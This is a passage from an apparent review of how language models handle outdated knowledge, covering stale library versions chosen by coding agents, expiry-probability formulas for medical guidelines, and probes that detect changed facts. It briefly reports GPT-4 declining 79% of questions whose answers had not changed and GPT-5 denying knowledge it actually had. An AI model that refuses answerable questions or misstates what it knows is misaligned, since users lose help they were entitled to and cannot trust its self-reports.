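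Newer models do better but still have trouble with functions that change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. It compared functions that were identical in every version with functions that the maintainers had added, removed or altered. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the changing ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. For most models, accuracy on the changing functions was lower for more recent library versions, and closeness to the cutoff did not explain the decline. Accuracy on medical guidelines declined in the same gradual way.

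Telling the models which version to write for did not improve their accuracy. Describing the required function raised it by 10 to 20 points, but part of that gain must come from clarifying the task, because the code alone often didn't show which function the programmer wanted. Letting three of the models reason at length raised their scores, but the gap still widened in newer versions.

When the models chose the wrong function, they usually chose another real one from the same library or invented one. They rarely chose a real function that was missing from the requested version. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If it uses a familiar older function that still runs, no error message prompts it to look.

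A model given new documentation may still not use it correctly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of 270 API changes. On average, 74.64% of the resulting programs adopted the change at least partly, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. Telling the models to check the code against the documentation, or to reason first, raised the rate by about 11 points. Outdated knowledge explains only some of the failures. Among programs that did not adopt the change, 16.4% used the old API and 42.1% left out the function altogether.

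Liu and colleagues tried to remove deprecated functions from three small models with "unlearning", further training that makes a chosen output less likely. The best of eight methods greatly reduced deprecated calls while preserving most other behaviour. Functions deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it. A developer would also have to repeat the process as libraries change.

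### Coding agents that look up versions

PinTrace made models choose versions from memory, but a coding agent can ask a package registry, the online catalogue from which programmers install libraries. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two agents on 60 tasks in October 2026, running each task three times. They counted a version as stale if it excluded the latest release, whether or not it had a known vulnerability. These are the stale runs, out of those in which the agent used the expected library:

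| Registry or system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated project tasks) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached 7.0.1. The same model can therefore choose current versions in one part of a project and versions that are years old in another, depending on whether it used a tool. Some of the older versions in the table were sensible because the newest release would not have worked with the rest of the project.

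Sharma and colleagues then added a program, YUL, that compares each version with the registry before the agent can save it. If the version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and supplies the latest number. YUL corrected 39 of 42 stale runs for Claude and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes suspected the correction was an attack. In one run, it reasoned that version 7 did not exist, much as Gemini 3 had rejected the current date. Claude raised no such objection, probably because its software labels these messages as coming from a trusted check, while DeepSeek received them as unexplained error text.

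The latest release is usually a good default, but it can have an unfixed vulnerability, so an agent also needs to check advisories. In October 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the code-hosting site had begun doing this automatically for its own agent. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a tool that lets other agents search its advisory database when a programmer asks them to. The next month, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that the automatic check had been extended to Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work on the site. The check is on by default, and the agent tries to fix any problem before it finishes.

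Records from before these checks became common show why they are needed. Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 changes to the libraries used in popular GitHub projects. Agents adding or updating a library chose a version with an already public vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The comparison is rough because the agents and people may have been doing different work. Both rates are far below those in PinTrace, which covered only libraries with a history of vulnerabilities and included flaws that became public after the models' training.

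GitHub's automatic check covers libraries that an agent adds, but not those already in a project. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), every agent configuration installed the vulnerable versions a project had already pinned, including cryptography 41.0.3, in all 30 of its runs. GitHub's Dependabot can alert a project's owners to such versions, and since April 2026 they have been able to assign the alert to a coding agent. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) advises them to review the agent's fix, because it may be incomplete or cause new problems.

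## Estimating the chance that a claim has expired

A coding agent that can look things up in a registry within seconds and a model that answers from memory both need a reason to check one claim and not another. That reason can be the claim's expiry probability, the chance that a claim correct at the cutoff is no longer correct today. A rough estimate combines the time since the cutoff with the claim's volatility.

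### Measuring temporal calibration

In the earlier example, a model's confidence stayed at 90% while its accuracy fell to 81%, an error of nine percentage points. Real answers vary in confidence, so researchers usually calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers by confidence, divide them into ten equal groups, and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these differences, so a perfect score is zero. Repeating the calculation at later dates measures temporal calibration.

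A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

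Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured ECE and AUROC for two small question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018. The accuracy of T5, the system that answers from memory, was 36.0% against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against those for 2021. Its ECE roughly doubled from 0.13, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.77. They also identified a confidence threshold above which 55% of T5's answers were right in 2018. By 2021, only 27.2% of the answers above that threshold were right.

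### Discounting confidence for age

For an answer to be right today, it normally has to have been right at the cutoff and to have stayed right since. So:

confidence today = confidence at the cutoff × chance that the claim still holds

In the example, a tenth of the answers that were right at the cutoff expired, so an answer that was right then has a 90% chance of still being right. Multiplying this by the 90% chance that the answer was right at the cutoff gives the correct confidence of 81%.

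The chance that a claim still holds depends on how often such claims change. Suppose they change at a constant rate of r times a year, and the gap is t years. If we divide the gap into n short, equal periods, the chance of a change in each period is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance that the claim has expired is therefore 1 − exp(−rt).

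Suppose a publisher revises a guideline every five years on average, and a model has a gap of 1.5 years. The rate is 0.2 revisions a year, rt is 0.3, and the chance of at least one revision is about 26%. But a revision usually leaves most of the recommendations unchanged. If a fifth of them change each time, the rate for any one recommendation is 0.04 a year, and the chance that it has expired is about 6%. A model that was 90% confident in the recommendation at its cutoff should now be about 85% confident.

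The assumption that a fifth change comes from cardiology. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports on 619 strong recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines. The next edition kept 80.0% of them, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%. It kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials but only 73.7% of those based on expert opinion. With the same five-year cycle and 1.5-year gap, the formula gives:

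| What may have changed | Changes per year | Expiry probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the guideline | 0.2 | 26% |
| One recommendation | 0.04 | 6% |
| One recommendation based on several randomised trials | 0.019 | 3% |
| One recommendation based on expert opinion | 0.053 | 8% |
| Security status of a library with six advisories a year | 6 | over 99.9% |

For the library, the chance of a new advisory is 39% after one month. Not every advisory affects the version a model recommends, but even if only one in six does, the chance that the recommendation has expired after 1.5 years is 78%, so a programmer should assume that a version the model remembers needs checking. Whether a 6% chance justifies a warning about a medical recommendation depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

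The 6% is only a rough average. Individual heart guidelines kept between 15.4% and 94.1% of their recommendations, which would put the expiry probability between 2% and 22%. A recommendation's survival also doesn't prove that anyone checked it. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) traced 1,106 recommendations through partial updates of nine NICE guidelines, with a median of 7.2 years between versions. NICE deleted or replaced 18% of them, close to the cardiology figure, but it had not formally reviewed the evidence for 71%. Of the 33 replacements with a recorded reason, 21 reflected new evidence and 11 only a change in writing style.

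### When the rate is not constant

NICE's COVID-19 guidelines provide a check on the formula, because McFarlane and colleagues published both the daily rate of change and how long the recommendations lasted. If the rate had been constant, it would have produced the lifetimes marked "formula" here, in days:

| Recommendations | A quarter changed | Half changed | Three-quarters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
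| All, formula | 186 | 448 | 897 |
| All, observed | 332 | 739 | 781 |
| Drug treatment, formula | 148 | 357 | 715 |
| Drug treatment, observed | 161 | 335 | 775 |

The formula fits the drug recommendations quite well, perhaps because trial results arrived throughout the pandemic. But it fits the full set badly, because a constant rate can't account for whole guidelines ending at once.

The formula fails most clearly on scheduled changes. The written-form rule for German tenants had a known end date of January 1, 2025, so the chance that it had expired was close to zero the day before and close to one that morning. A model needs to store the date in such cases, because no yearly rate can replace it. Regular revision cycles cause a milder version of the same problem. The formula gives the same 26% for a guideline revised a month before the cutoff and one revised four years before, though the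 second is much more likely to have a new edition by now.

A more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, lets the risk of expiry change as a claim ages. The chance that a claim lasts at least t years becomes exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the timescale and κ sets how the risk changes. The risk is constant if κ is 1, rises with age if κ is above 1, and falls with age if κ is below 1.

Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 90% of American guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and half after 5.8, which implies a κ of about 4. On that curve, a new guideline has a 0.3% chance of expiring within 1.5 years, while one still valid after five years has a 50% chance of expiring in the next 1.5 years. A constant expiry rate with the same median would give 16% for both. Two estimates from 17 guidelines aren't enough to determine the curve precisely, but they support using a guideline's age as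 well as the model's. Shekelle's team recommended reassessing guidelines every three years, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*.

Other kinds of information show the opposite pattern. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) tracked 11,157 items of text from 107 Wikipedia articles and found κ below 1 in every group where items changed, meaning that the longer an item had lasted, the less likely it was to change. Part of this may come from mixing items that change at different rates, since the fast-changing ones drop out early and leave the stable ones. Many of the changes were probably edits to wording, since the median opening sentence lasted 43 days and few subjects change that fast.

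Karhade also found that a search system can do worse by applying one rate to every fact than by ignoring age. On artificial data with four kinds of facts, using a single rate lowered the ranking score from 0.274 to 0.015, because the system ranked permanent facts low for being old. Separate rates for each kind, setting and individual raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score from ignoring age.

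Another problem is that the formula treats a sudden reversal the same as a small change in dose. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* defines a reversal as a case in which a society's newest guideline advises against a practice it used to recommend and offers no replacement. The formula also gives little warning of rare events. The doctrine that the US Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* had lasted forty years, so a rate of one change in forty years would have given an expiry probability of about 4% over 1.5 years.

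Such a ruling also makes many claims stale at once. Suppose an answer contains ten recommendations, each with a 6% chance of having expired. If they change independently, the chance that at least one is stale is about 45%. If they all come from the same guideline and can change only when a new edition appears, the chance is about 23%, but a new edition will probably change several of them. A model that is well calibrated over many years can therefore still be badly wrong about a whole subject in a single year.

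Finally, if a claim has never changed, the formula gives it a rate of zero and so treats it as permanent. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to predict which posts, such as head coach or head of government, had changed hands since a model's cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.709 for posts that had also changed hands before the cutoff, but 0.500, no better than chance, for posts that hadn't. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better on both groups. A partial remedy is to use the average rate for similar claims. For example, a first recommendation on a new drug could start with the average rate for drug recommendations in its field.

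### Predicting how long a fact will last

Most claims don't come with a rate of change, so a system has to estimate one from the wording. Zhang and Choi called this task fact-duration prediction. They trained a small language model on dated facts from Wikidata, a public database, to predict how long a statement would stay true. For "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens," the answer is four years. The best version assigned probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. The researchers then multiplied a system's confidence in each answer by the predicted chance that the fact would stay true for longer than the time between the system's training data and the question.

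They tested this on 322 questions from real web searches, 157 of which had a new answer by 2021. Besides T5, they used DPR, which reads passages from Wikipedia before it answers. They ran DPR with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and with a 2021 copy. These are the results against the 2021 answers:

| System | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy above the 2018 confidence level (target 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2% |
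| T5, confidence adjusted | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3% |
| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4% |
| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia, confidence adjusted | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5% |
| DPR, 2021 Wikipedia | 0.370 | 0.636 | 25.4% |

Adjusting DPR's confidence improved its calibration more than giving it the newer documents did. But adjustment leaves its answers unchanged, so it can't replace updating. The newer documents raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6%, which is still very low. A current system that searches well would probably gain much more from fresh documents.

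Much of the improvement in ECE also came from lowering confidence overall. When the researchers lowered every answer's confidence by the same amount, matching the average confidence of the per-fact method, ECE fell to 0.180 for T5 and 0.259 for DPR. Predicting a duration for each fact reduced ECE further, but T5's AUROC hardly changed, so the adjustment did not help T5 separate right answers from wrong ones.

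The duration estimates were rough. About 65% were within three years of the true figure, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average, but the mean error was more than eight years. The method also ignores when a fact became true. If a president serves for four years and took office three years before the cutoff, only one year is left, but the method compares the time since the cutoff with the full four years.

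Zhang and Choi compared this with GPT-4, which could decline a question because its knowledge might be too old. It declined 95% of questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not, so a refusal was only weak evidence that an answer had changed.

More recent models can estimate volatility directly, though not precisely. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) asked models to sort 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer would change, from "within an hour" to "never". Without examples, six models chose the expected class for 29% to 40% of the questions and came within one class for 60% to 76%. An error of one class can greatly change the estimated chance of expiry. With a gap of 1.5 years, a claim that changes once a year has a 78% chance of having expired, compared with 39% for one that changes every three years.

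Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned the expected classes, and human judgments matched 76% of those in a sample. Models did worse on questions whose answers change faster at some times than at others, such as who leads the Olympic medal table. COVID-19 treatment was another example, since drug advice changed within a year during the pandemic but may now stay the same for much longer.

### Sorting lasting questions from changeable ones

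A simpler approach is to ask only whether the answer can change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to do this, using labelled questions in seven languages. Most of the questions came from users of a chat assistant. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B. Random answers would score 0.637.

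The researchers then tested whether the classifier's probability that a question has a lasting answer helps predict when a model is right. They added it to five measures of how unsure Llama 3.1 8B was about its answers. Across six sets of questions and three ways of scoring, the classifier's probability gave the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons, either alone or combined with those measures.

Most of the gains were small. The best AUROC rose by 0.03 on two of the six sets, rose by less on two, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.02 on the last. The score used for calibration measures how much accuracy improves when a system rejects its least certain answers, and its largest gain was 0.02. The classifier's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, partly because a lasting answer can still be obscure. Only about a tenth of the questions in these sets had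 answers that could change, so the test also had little room to show a benefit for stale claims.

The classifier wrongly labelled "Which tea is the healthiest?" as having a lasting answer and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. It made the second kind of error twice as often, which is usually safer. But the tea question resembles medical advice, and its answer depends on what researchers have found so far, even though it mentions no date, office or current event.

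### Anticipating a guideline's next revision

A model that could predict what a guideline committee will change would not need an average rate. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, describes a test of this using a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In August 2025, two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, received the 2021 edition and had to propose an update. The committee's drafts were confidential. When the new edition appeared in October, two specialists identified 30 substantive changes and gave half a point for a partial prediction. The scores by subject, in percent:

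| Subject | Changes | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and biology | 3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| First treatment | 8 | 43.8 | 56.3 |
| Treatment after relapse | 6 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Special situations | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 40 | 36.7 |

A third doctor, who didn't know which model had written which proposal, gave similar scores of 38.3% and 35%.

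The models were best at predicting changes that followed from a prominent trial or a new international classification. They missed all four changes to radiotherapy. They also predicted changes that didn't happen, treating early results as reasons to change practice at once. They predicted that one drug combination would replace another, but the committee listed both as options. They presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the standard of care in Germany. Of the 26 publications that the committee added to its references, o4-mini-high cited three and Gemini one.

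These models could search for evidence published up to the month of the test. A model relying on memory that is a year or more old would probably do worse, although newer models may do better than these two. The test also covers only one guideline, and proposing an update is harder than judging which existing advice is at risk. Still, a model that warned only about the changes it could predict would not have warned a doctor about most of the changes in this edition.

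### From office-holders to expert consensus

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from facts unlike clinical advice. Zhang and Choi trained on database entries about facts such as people's jobs and teams. Elbadry and colleagues used heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and left medical guidelines, legislation and software interfaces to future work. Karhade used simulated patient records, in which a patient's blood pressure changes but the advice on treating it does not.

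A football club normally has one head coach, and when the coach leaves, the old answer is wrong from a known date. Medical consensus often changes without such a clear date. A committee may keep a recommendation but lower its strength or apply it to fewer patients, and the evidence may have shifted two years before the new edition of the guideline. Another country's committee may not change its advice at all. Training a method on how long coaches keep their jobs therefore doesn't teach it to predict when a trial will overturn a treatment.

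The arithmetic carries over if the rate comes from the right field. Guideline bodies, legislatures and vulnerability databases all keep dated histories that can be used to calculate it. In medicine, accounting for the quality of the evidence may improve the estimate. In the cardiology study, the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted in a later edition were about three times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those based on several trials. But Martínez García and colleagues found no clear link between a recommendation's strength and whether it was replaced, though with only 105 recommendations to compare, they could easily have missed one.

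May's design could test whether models can estimate better than such averages. Before a committee publishes its next edition, a model would estimate the chance that each recommendation in the current one has expired, including those the committee later leaves unchanged. Researchers could then calculate the ECE and AUROC and compare them with the scores from assigning 6% to every recommendation.

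## Whether a model can tell that its own answer is stale

A model's confidence mostly reflects how well it has learned an answer, and it can learn an answer very well before that answer goes out of date. Confidence therefore may not be a better guide than assigning 6% to every recommendation, even though it differs from answer to answer and needs no history of past revisions.

### Why confidence misses stale answers

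One measure of a model's confidence is token entropy, the next-word uncertainty measured in the Chinese law study. Another is semantic entropy, which is high when the model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers also train classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

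None of these methods checks whether the world has changed. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. A model that strongly links Tuchel with the club may give his name every time, so a consistency check would rate the answer as reliable. Across six models, an entropy threshold missed an average of 55% of answers of this kind, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

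Classifiers that read hidden states have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted two models' wrong answers by whether they depended on what the model had learned about the question's subject. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a real association between Obama and the city. On Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated such errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors not based on an association. Training a model to refuse worked for 33% of the errors based on an association and 82% of the others.

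The researchers conclude that a model's hidden states mainly show whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether that information is true. A stale answer may be even harder to detect, because the model is recalling a fact exactly as its training text stated it.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry's team therefore trained a classifier to answer a different question: has this fact changed since the model's cutoff? They took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. From these they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a year between 2010 and 2026 in which one person or organisation held the role throughout. They counted a fact as "drifted" if its holder at the cutoff differed from its holder in April 2026. They then defined five categories of answer, shown here with examples from Llama 2:

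| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba, not Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel, not Luis Enrique |
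| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf, not Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić, not Jelavić |

Only the obsolete-current answers were still right at the cutoff. Tuchel had left Paris before Llama 2's training ended, so a newer cutoff alone might not have corrected that answer. Stale answers were also a minority of the errors on drifted facts. About 72% of the answers in the last three categories, across all six models, were confabulations, though gaps in Wikidata may account for some of these. The "drifted" label therefore means that the answer to a question has changed, regardless of what the model says.

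The classifier is a linear probe. As the model begins its answer, the researchers record its hidden state at one layer, a list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

A positive score predicts that the fact has changed. Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, not the model. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about the same fact together so that the probe could not rely on memorising which posts had new holders.

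The year in the question offered another shortcut, since the drifted questions mostly concerned recent years. With all years included, the probes had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then trained and tested them only on years after each model's cutoff year, which lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.93. These are the stricter results beside three other methods:

| Model | Cutoff used | Drift probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Truthfulness classifier |
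|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. These methods were not trained to detect drift, so this isn't a fair comparison of detectors, but it does show that confidence can't replace a measure of change.

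The probe also separated stale recall from anachronisms, so it was detecting more than old names. Both kinds of answer name someone who left before the cutoff, but the fact has changed since the cutoff only in stale recall. For Llama 2, the average score was +4.09 for stale recall and −5.66 for anachronisms, and the signs were the same in the other five models.

### Separate from confidence, and from the answer

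The drift probe weights the numbers in the hidden state very differently from the probes for correctness and uncertainty, which suggests that drift is not just low confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosines between the drift probe and the other probes were all at most 0.09 in absolute value, so the directions were within about 5 degrees of perpendicular.

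The angles alone are weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too. A stronger test removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe. The probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Removing ten directions for either property changed it by at most 0.006.

The information evidently doesn't stop a model from giving the old name. To find out why, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the chosen word, and found almost the same pattern for stale answers as for confabulated ones. But a second probe distinguished the two kinds of answer from the hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. When the researchers removed a direction that separated stale from correct answers about heads of government, none of 300 Llama 2 answers changed, and fewer than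 10% did on the other models tested.

They conclude that a model compares rival names as it recalls a fact and stores the result, but doesn't use it in its answer. The evidence that the result goes unused is indirect, because the direction they removed shared less than 2% of its variance with the drift probe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe's own signal affects the answer.

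### Choosing which answers to check

A system can use the probe's score to decide which answers to look up. The researchers simulated this by ranking the test questions, replacing the answers to the top 20% with the correct ones from Wikidata, and leaving the others alone. These are the shares of stale facts that each ranking caught:

| Ranking | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
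| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the drift probe, 73.0% with entropy and 71.7% with random checks. With entropy, 29% of the questions had to be checked to match the probe's accuracy at 20%. A real search would sometimes fail to find the right answer, which would reduce all these gains.

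Entropy's 45% is surprisingly high for a measure with an average AUROC of 0.53, so the size of the gap between it and the probe is uncertain. In a second test, on four models, the researchers counted only errors in which the model named a real holder. The drift probe caught 66% of these, compared with 34% for the best confidence-based method.

The correctness probe had the same access to hidden states as the drift probe but caught less than half as many stale facts, so access alone evidently does not explain the drift probe's results. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reached a similar view of correctness in general. On three knowledge tests, a simple hidden-state classifier did worse than the best measure of the models' own outputs in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. It usually did better only on a fourth test, which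 covered common misconceptions.

### What the probe could be reading

A model's parameters contain nothing from after its training data ends, so the probe can't be detecting news of the change. But the parameters can contain reasons to expect a change. For example, Pennsylvania bars governors from serving more than two terms in a row, and Governor Tom Wolf's second term was due to end in January 2023. A model trained on text up to September 2022 could have learned that he was about to leave office.

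The probe may therefore be detecting how changeable a fact is. *MuLan* (2024) had already found that a classifier can use a model's hidden states to separate changeable facts from permanent ones fairly easily. To test this explanation, Elbadry's team compared the probe with the constant-rate expiry formula. For posts that had changed hands before the cutoff, the probe's AUROC was 0.905, against 0.709 for the formula. For posts that had not, the formula could do no better than chance, while the probe's AUROC was 0.777.

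So the probe uses more information than a count of past changes. It may still be detecting volatility, because a count is only a crude estimate of it. The formula ignores how long the holder had served by the cutoff, whether an election was due, and the type of post, such as a coaching job or the ownership of a company. A model could have learned all of these. The type of post can't fully explain the probe's advantage, because the probe also beat the formula within each of the four types, by 0.11 to 0.16.

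The researchers then gave identical prompts to pairs of models with different cutoffs. The answers to the questions had changed between the two cutoffs, so the facts had drifted only for the older model. The older model had the higher drift score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers argue that fixed features of the question can't explain this.

That argument is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because each model has its own probe, trained on its own labels. For example, many US governors took office in January 2023. Those changes count as drift for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2.5, whose cutoff is June 2024. Two classifiers given only the wording of the questions could learn this difference from the labels, and would then also give different scores to the same question.

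The study did not train a text-only classifier on each model's drift labels, which would have been a better control. In two other papers, most of what a probe could detect was probably a property of the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tried to predict whether a small Qwen model would answer correctly. Predictions from the model's hidden states beat the best prediction from features of the question by at most about three points, which is within the range of chance. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that the failures of five other models on a question predicted a model's own failure better than any probe of its hidden states did.

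Two of the drift results are evidence that the probes do not rely only on the wording of the prompts. When the researchers deleted words about time from the prompts, the average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881. When they extended the data to 18 kinds of fact and tested each probe on a kind it had not trained on, the average was 0.821, so the signal is not limited to one kind of fact, such as who is governor.

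But the first result also fits the volatility explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model with no date in its prompt tends to assume a year close to the end of its training, so it cannot reliably work out how much time has passed. If the probe still works without the date, it is probably detecting how likely the fact was to change soon, rather than whether it has changed by the year in question. The score would then be an estimate of expiry probability that draws on more than a yearly average. It would still give little warning of unexpected changes, such as a sudden resignation.

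### Why the result may not carry over to expert advice

The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and none of the facts was medical or legal. The probe did best on facts that people write about often. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the highest number of dated mentions in a large public text collection and 0.782 for the quarter with the lowest. People have had little time to write about new clinical recommendations.

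The closest medical parallel is discouraging. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on 22 models to predict the strength of the evidence for a medical claim. The median AUROC was 0.72, but a classifier that only counted words and word fragments reached 0.79. Probes trained on two systems for grading evidence and tested on a third did no better than chance. A drift probe trained on facts about football coaches might do equally badly on facts about antibiotics.

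Drift probes are also hard to train for a new model, because the developer needs examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and there are few of these at first. The researchers tested their probes on new facts from the same period as the training facts, and did not test whether a probe trained on changes up to 2026 would detect those of 2027. The method still works when the cutoff is uncertain. When they assumed the date could be wrong by a year in either direction and discarded the affected training facts, the AUROC on the 18 kinds of fact fell from 0.882 to 0.840.

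### What models say they know

Users can't see hidden states, so they depend on a model's statements about its own knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these statements in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated American financial facts. They were interested in backtesting, in which analysts ask a model to "predict" past markets and need to be sure it hasn't already learned the outcome.

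One question asks for the US inflation rate in June 2023 and offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. A separate prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model doesn't know and is guessing. The researchers could then compare a model's accuracy with its claims about whether it knew the answer.

They also removed some easy points. In 47% of the numerical questions, repeating the previous month's value would have given the right answer, so they left these out of the accuracy score. For decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, they gave equal weight to increases, cuts and months without a change, because "unchanged" was right 78% of the time. That left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. The results for the four larger models were:

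| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5 answered correctly twice as often as it claimed to know the answer. The gap was widest for share prices, where it got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracy covers only the controlled ones. Picking the right value out of four is also easier than knowing it. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then chose the correct $55.51, as a person with a vague memory of the price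 might.

Even so, GPT-5's denials would make poor warnings. It denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts from before its knowledge ended, but got 75% of those right. It denied knowing all of the later ones, and got 33% right. A reader would see the same "I do not know" in both cases and couldn't tell an answer that was probably correct from a near-guess. OpenAI's newer models may describe their knowledge better.

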